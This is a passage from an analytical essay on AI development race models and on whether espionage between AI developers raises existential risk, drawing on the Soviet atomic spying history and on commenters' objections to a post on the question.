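Improving information about a rival's progress could thus destroy a fragile agreement before the information was good enough to support a sturdier one. This happens only at intermediate levels of trust, and only if stopping is irreversible. In the other paper, where firms can resume at any time, a shorter lag never makes the slowdown harder to sustain.

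No experiment has tested these predictions. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race always saw each other's moves. When the researchers simulated simple strategies competing, with higher-scoring ones spreading quickly, the most successful strategy at the highest level of risk started safe and then responded to its opponent's last move. That strategy can't work if the opponent's moves are hidden. But real players behaved much more randomly than this version of the simulation, so the researchers would have to hide some moves from them to find out how much visibility matters.

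### The argument that spying raises existential risk

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that AI espionage will probably increase existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. It starts from Armstrong and colleagues' model. Spying narrows the leader's lead, shows rivals where they stand and makes them more hostile, and the post considers each of these effects dangerous.

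The claim about information is the weakest of the three, because public information is often safer than private information when luck matters, and because a leader that spies on its follower makes the race safer.

The post acknowledges that a close race can be safer than an uneven one in "Safety Not Guaranteed", but argues that the increase in hostility from spying would outweigh this. It also warns that guarding against spying carries risks, since secrecy could make it harder to notice that an AI system has dangerous goals, and strict background checks might drive talented researchers from careful projects to careless ones.

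Its historical evidence comes from the Soviet spies in the American atomic bomb project, who passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which would mean spying saved two or three years.

Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spying saved any time. Soviet scientists checked the stolen data laboriously, partly because they feared it was American disinformation, and the checking may have taken as long as doing the work themselves. Gordin accepts that the data at least spared them a lot of uncertainty. The post mostly sides with Holloway, arguing that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, though it calls the estimate a subjective guess. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how many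 years the spies saved.

Even if the spies saved no time, they reduced the chance of a long delay to the Soviet bomb, and the post argues that this mattered. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter the Americans. Without the spies, the Korean War might have started later or not at all.

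This supports the claim that a small gain in speed can have large consequences, but it is poor evidence that spying makes developers less careful. American officials didn't know the extent of Soviet spying when they built the first bomb, so it can't have led them to cut safety. The Korean War was a consequence of the follower's success, and race models of accidents leave such consequences out.

### What the commenters objected to

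A commenter on the post pointed out a tension in its argument, because a leader can relax only if it knows it leads. If everyone kept their work secret and nobody spied, a cautious developer would have to assume its rivals were at least as advanced, so it would spend as little on safety as it could.

The author, who writes as GAA, replied that a project can keep its techniques secret while its general level of capability is public. Spying would then narrow the lead without revealing much about its size. The commenter asked how developers could disclose their level of capability honestly and credibly, a problem outside evaluators might help to solve.

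The objection is right about large leads. In the example above, a leader at 1.2 with a rival at 0.3 takes full precautions only once it knows the gap. But the commenter overstates the danger of not knowing it. In the basic model, the same leader chooses a safety level of 0.67 without any information about its rival, because it allows for weak rivals as well as strong ones.

The commenter also objected that race models leave out most of what rivals can do. A government that believed a rival was about to build a dangerous superintelligence might attack it, and a company might lobby for restrictions on a competitor or use commercial dirty tricks. Leaving out even one such move could make advice based on a model badly wrong. GAA found this interesting but was unsure whether it was correct or whether the models needed changing. Another commenter thought that applying this scepticism consistently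 would rule out almost any prediction.

The missing moves matter a great deal for espionage because intelligence about a rival's progress can provoke them. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Bas and Coe's finding that a state's estimated time to completing a weapon predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is arming. A spy's report that the leader is nearly finished might therefore lead a rival to attack instead of cutting back on safety.

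### How much hostility matters

In the basic formula, spying could reduce safety by increasing hostility, even if no capability leaks. In the running example (Δ = 0.4, e = 0.8), if spying raises enmity to 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4/1 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 60%. Leaking a fifth of the gap would have the same effect if enmity stayed at 0.8. If spying both raises enmity to 1 and closes a quarter of the gap, safety falls to 0.3.

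Hostility can also lower the leader's safety when the gap and prize effects would otherwise cancel out and leave it at 0.5. If the theft raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.4.

These calculations assume that spying makes both sides more hostile, but it would most obviously anger the victim. When a follower spies on a leader, the leader's anger has no effect in the basic model, because the leader's safety depends on how willing the follower is to let the leader win. The next table treats the two sides' enmity separately and adds Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of the race, with decisiveness m = 5.

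| Whose enmity rises from 0.8 to 1 | Disaster risk, basic model | Disaster risk, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 39% |
| The leader's | 50% | 42% |
| The follower's | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 60% | 52% |

The argument from hostility is therefore strongest if spying starts a quarrel that makes the spying side more hostile too, for example through arrests, sanctions or retaliation. Hostility can then matter more than the theft. At m = 5, halving the gap raises the risk to 47%, while greater hostility on both sides raises it to 52%. In the basic model, however, halving the gap is worse. GAA's judgement that enmity would outweigh the benefits of a closer race is therefore plausible when luck matters a lot, provided that spying raises enmity this much.

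The same commenter doubted that it does. Even allies spy on each other, and governments' outrage when they catch a spy is largely a ritual. A spying scandal seems minor compared with the fear that a rival will own a superintelligence, or build one with terrible values. The model partly supports this, because enmity already close to 1 has little room to rise. Going from 0.95 to 1 would reduce the leader's safety only from 0.42 to 0.40. Spying would do more harm between rivals on fairly good terms, such as two companies or two governments negotiating a joint slowdown.

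GAA agreed that governments expect some spying and hardly react when they find it, but argued that discovering an unsuspected spy in a very sensitive position is different. The post's main example is Alan Nunn May, a physicist in the atomic project whose spying came to light in 1946. The discovery may have reduced the chance that governments would hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body. That chance may have been small anyway, and the post accepts that the Cold War would have happened without the spies.

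Hostility also depends on who learns about the theft. Ted Hall, who gave the Soviet Union information on the atomic bomb, escaped prosecution because American officials didn't want to reveal that they could read secret Soviet messages. The public learned of his spying only in 1995, half a century after the information reached Soviet scientists, so the leak caused no public scandal at the time.
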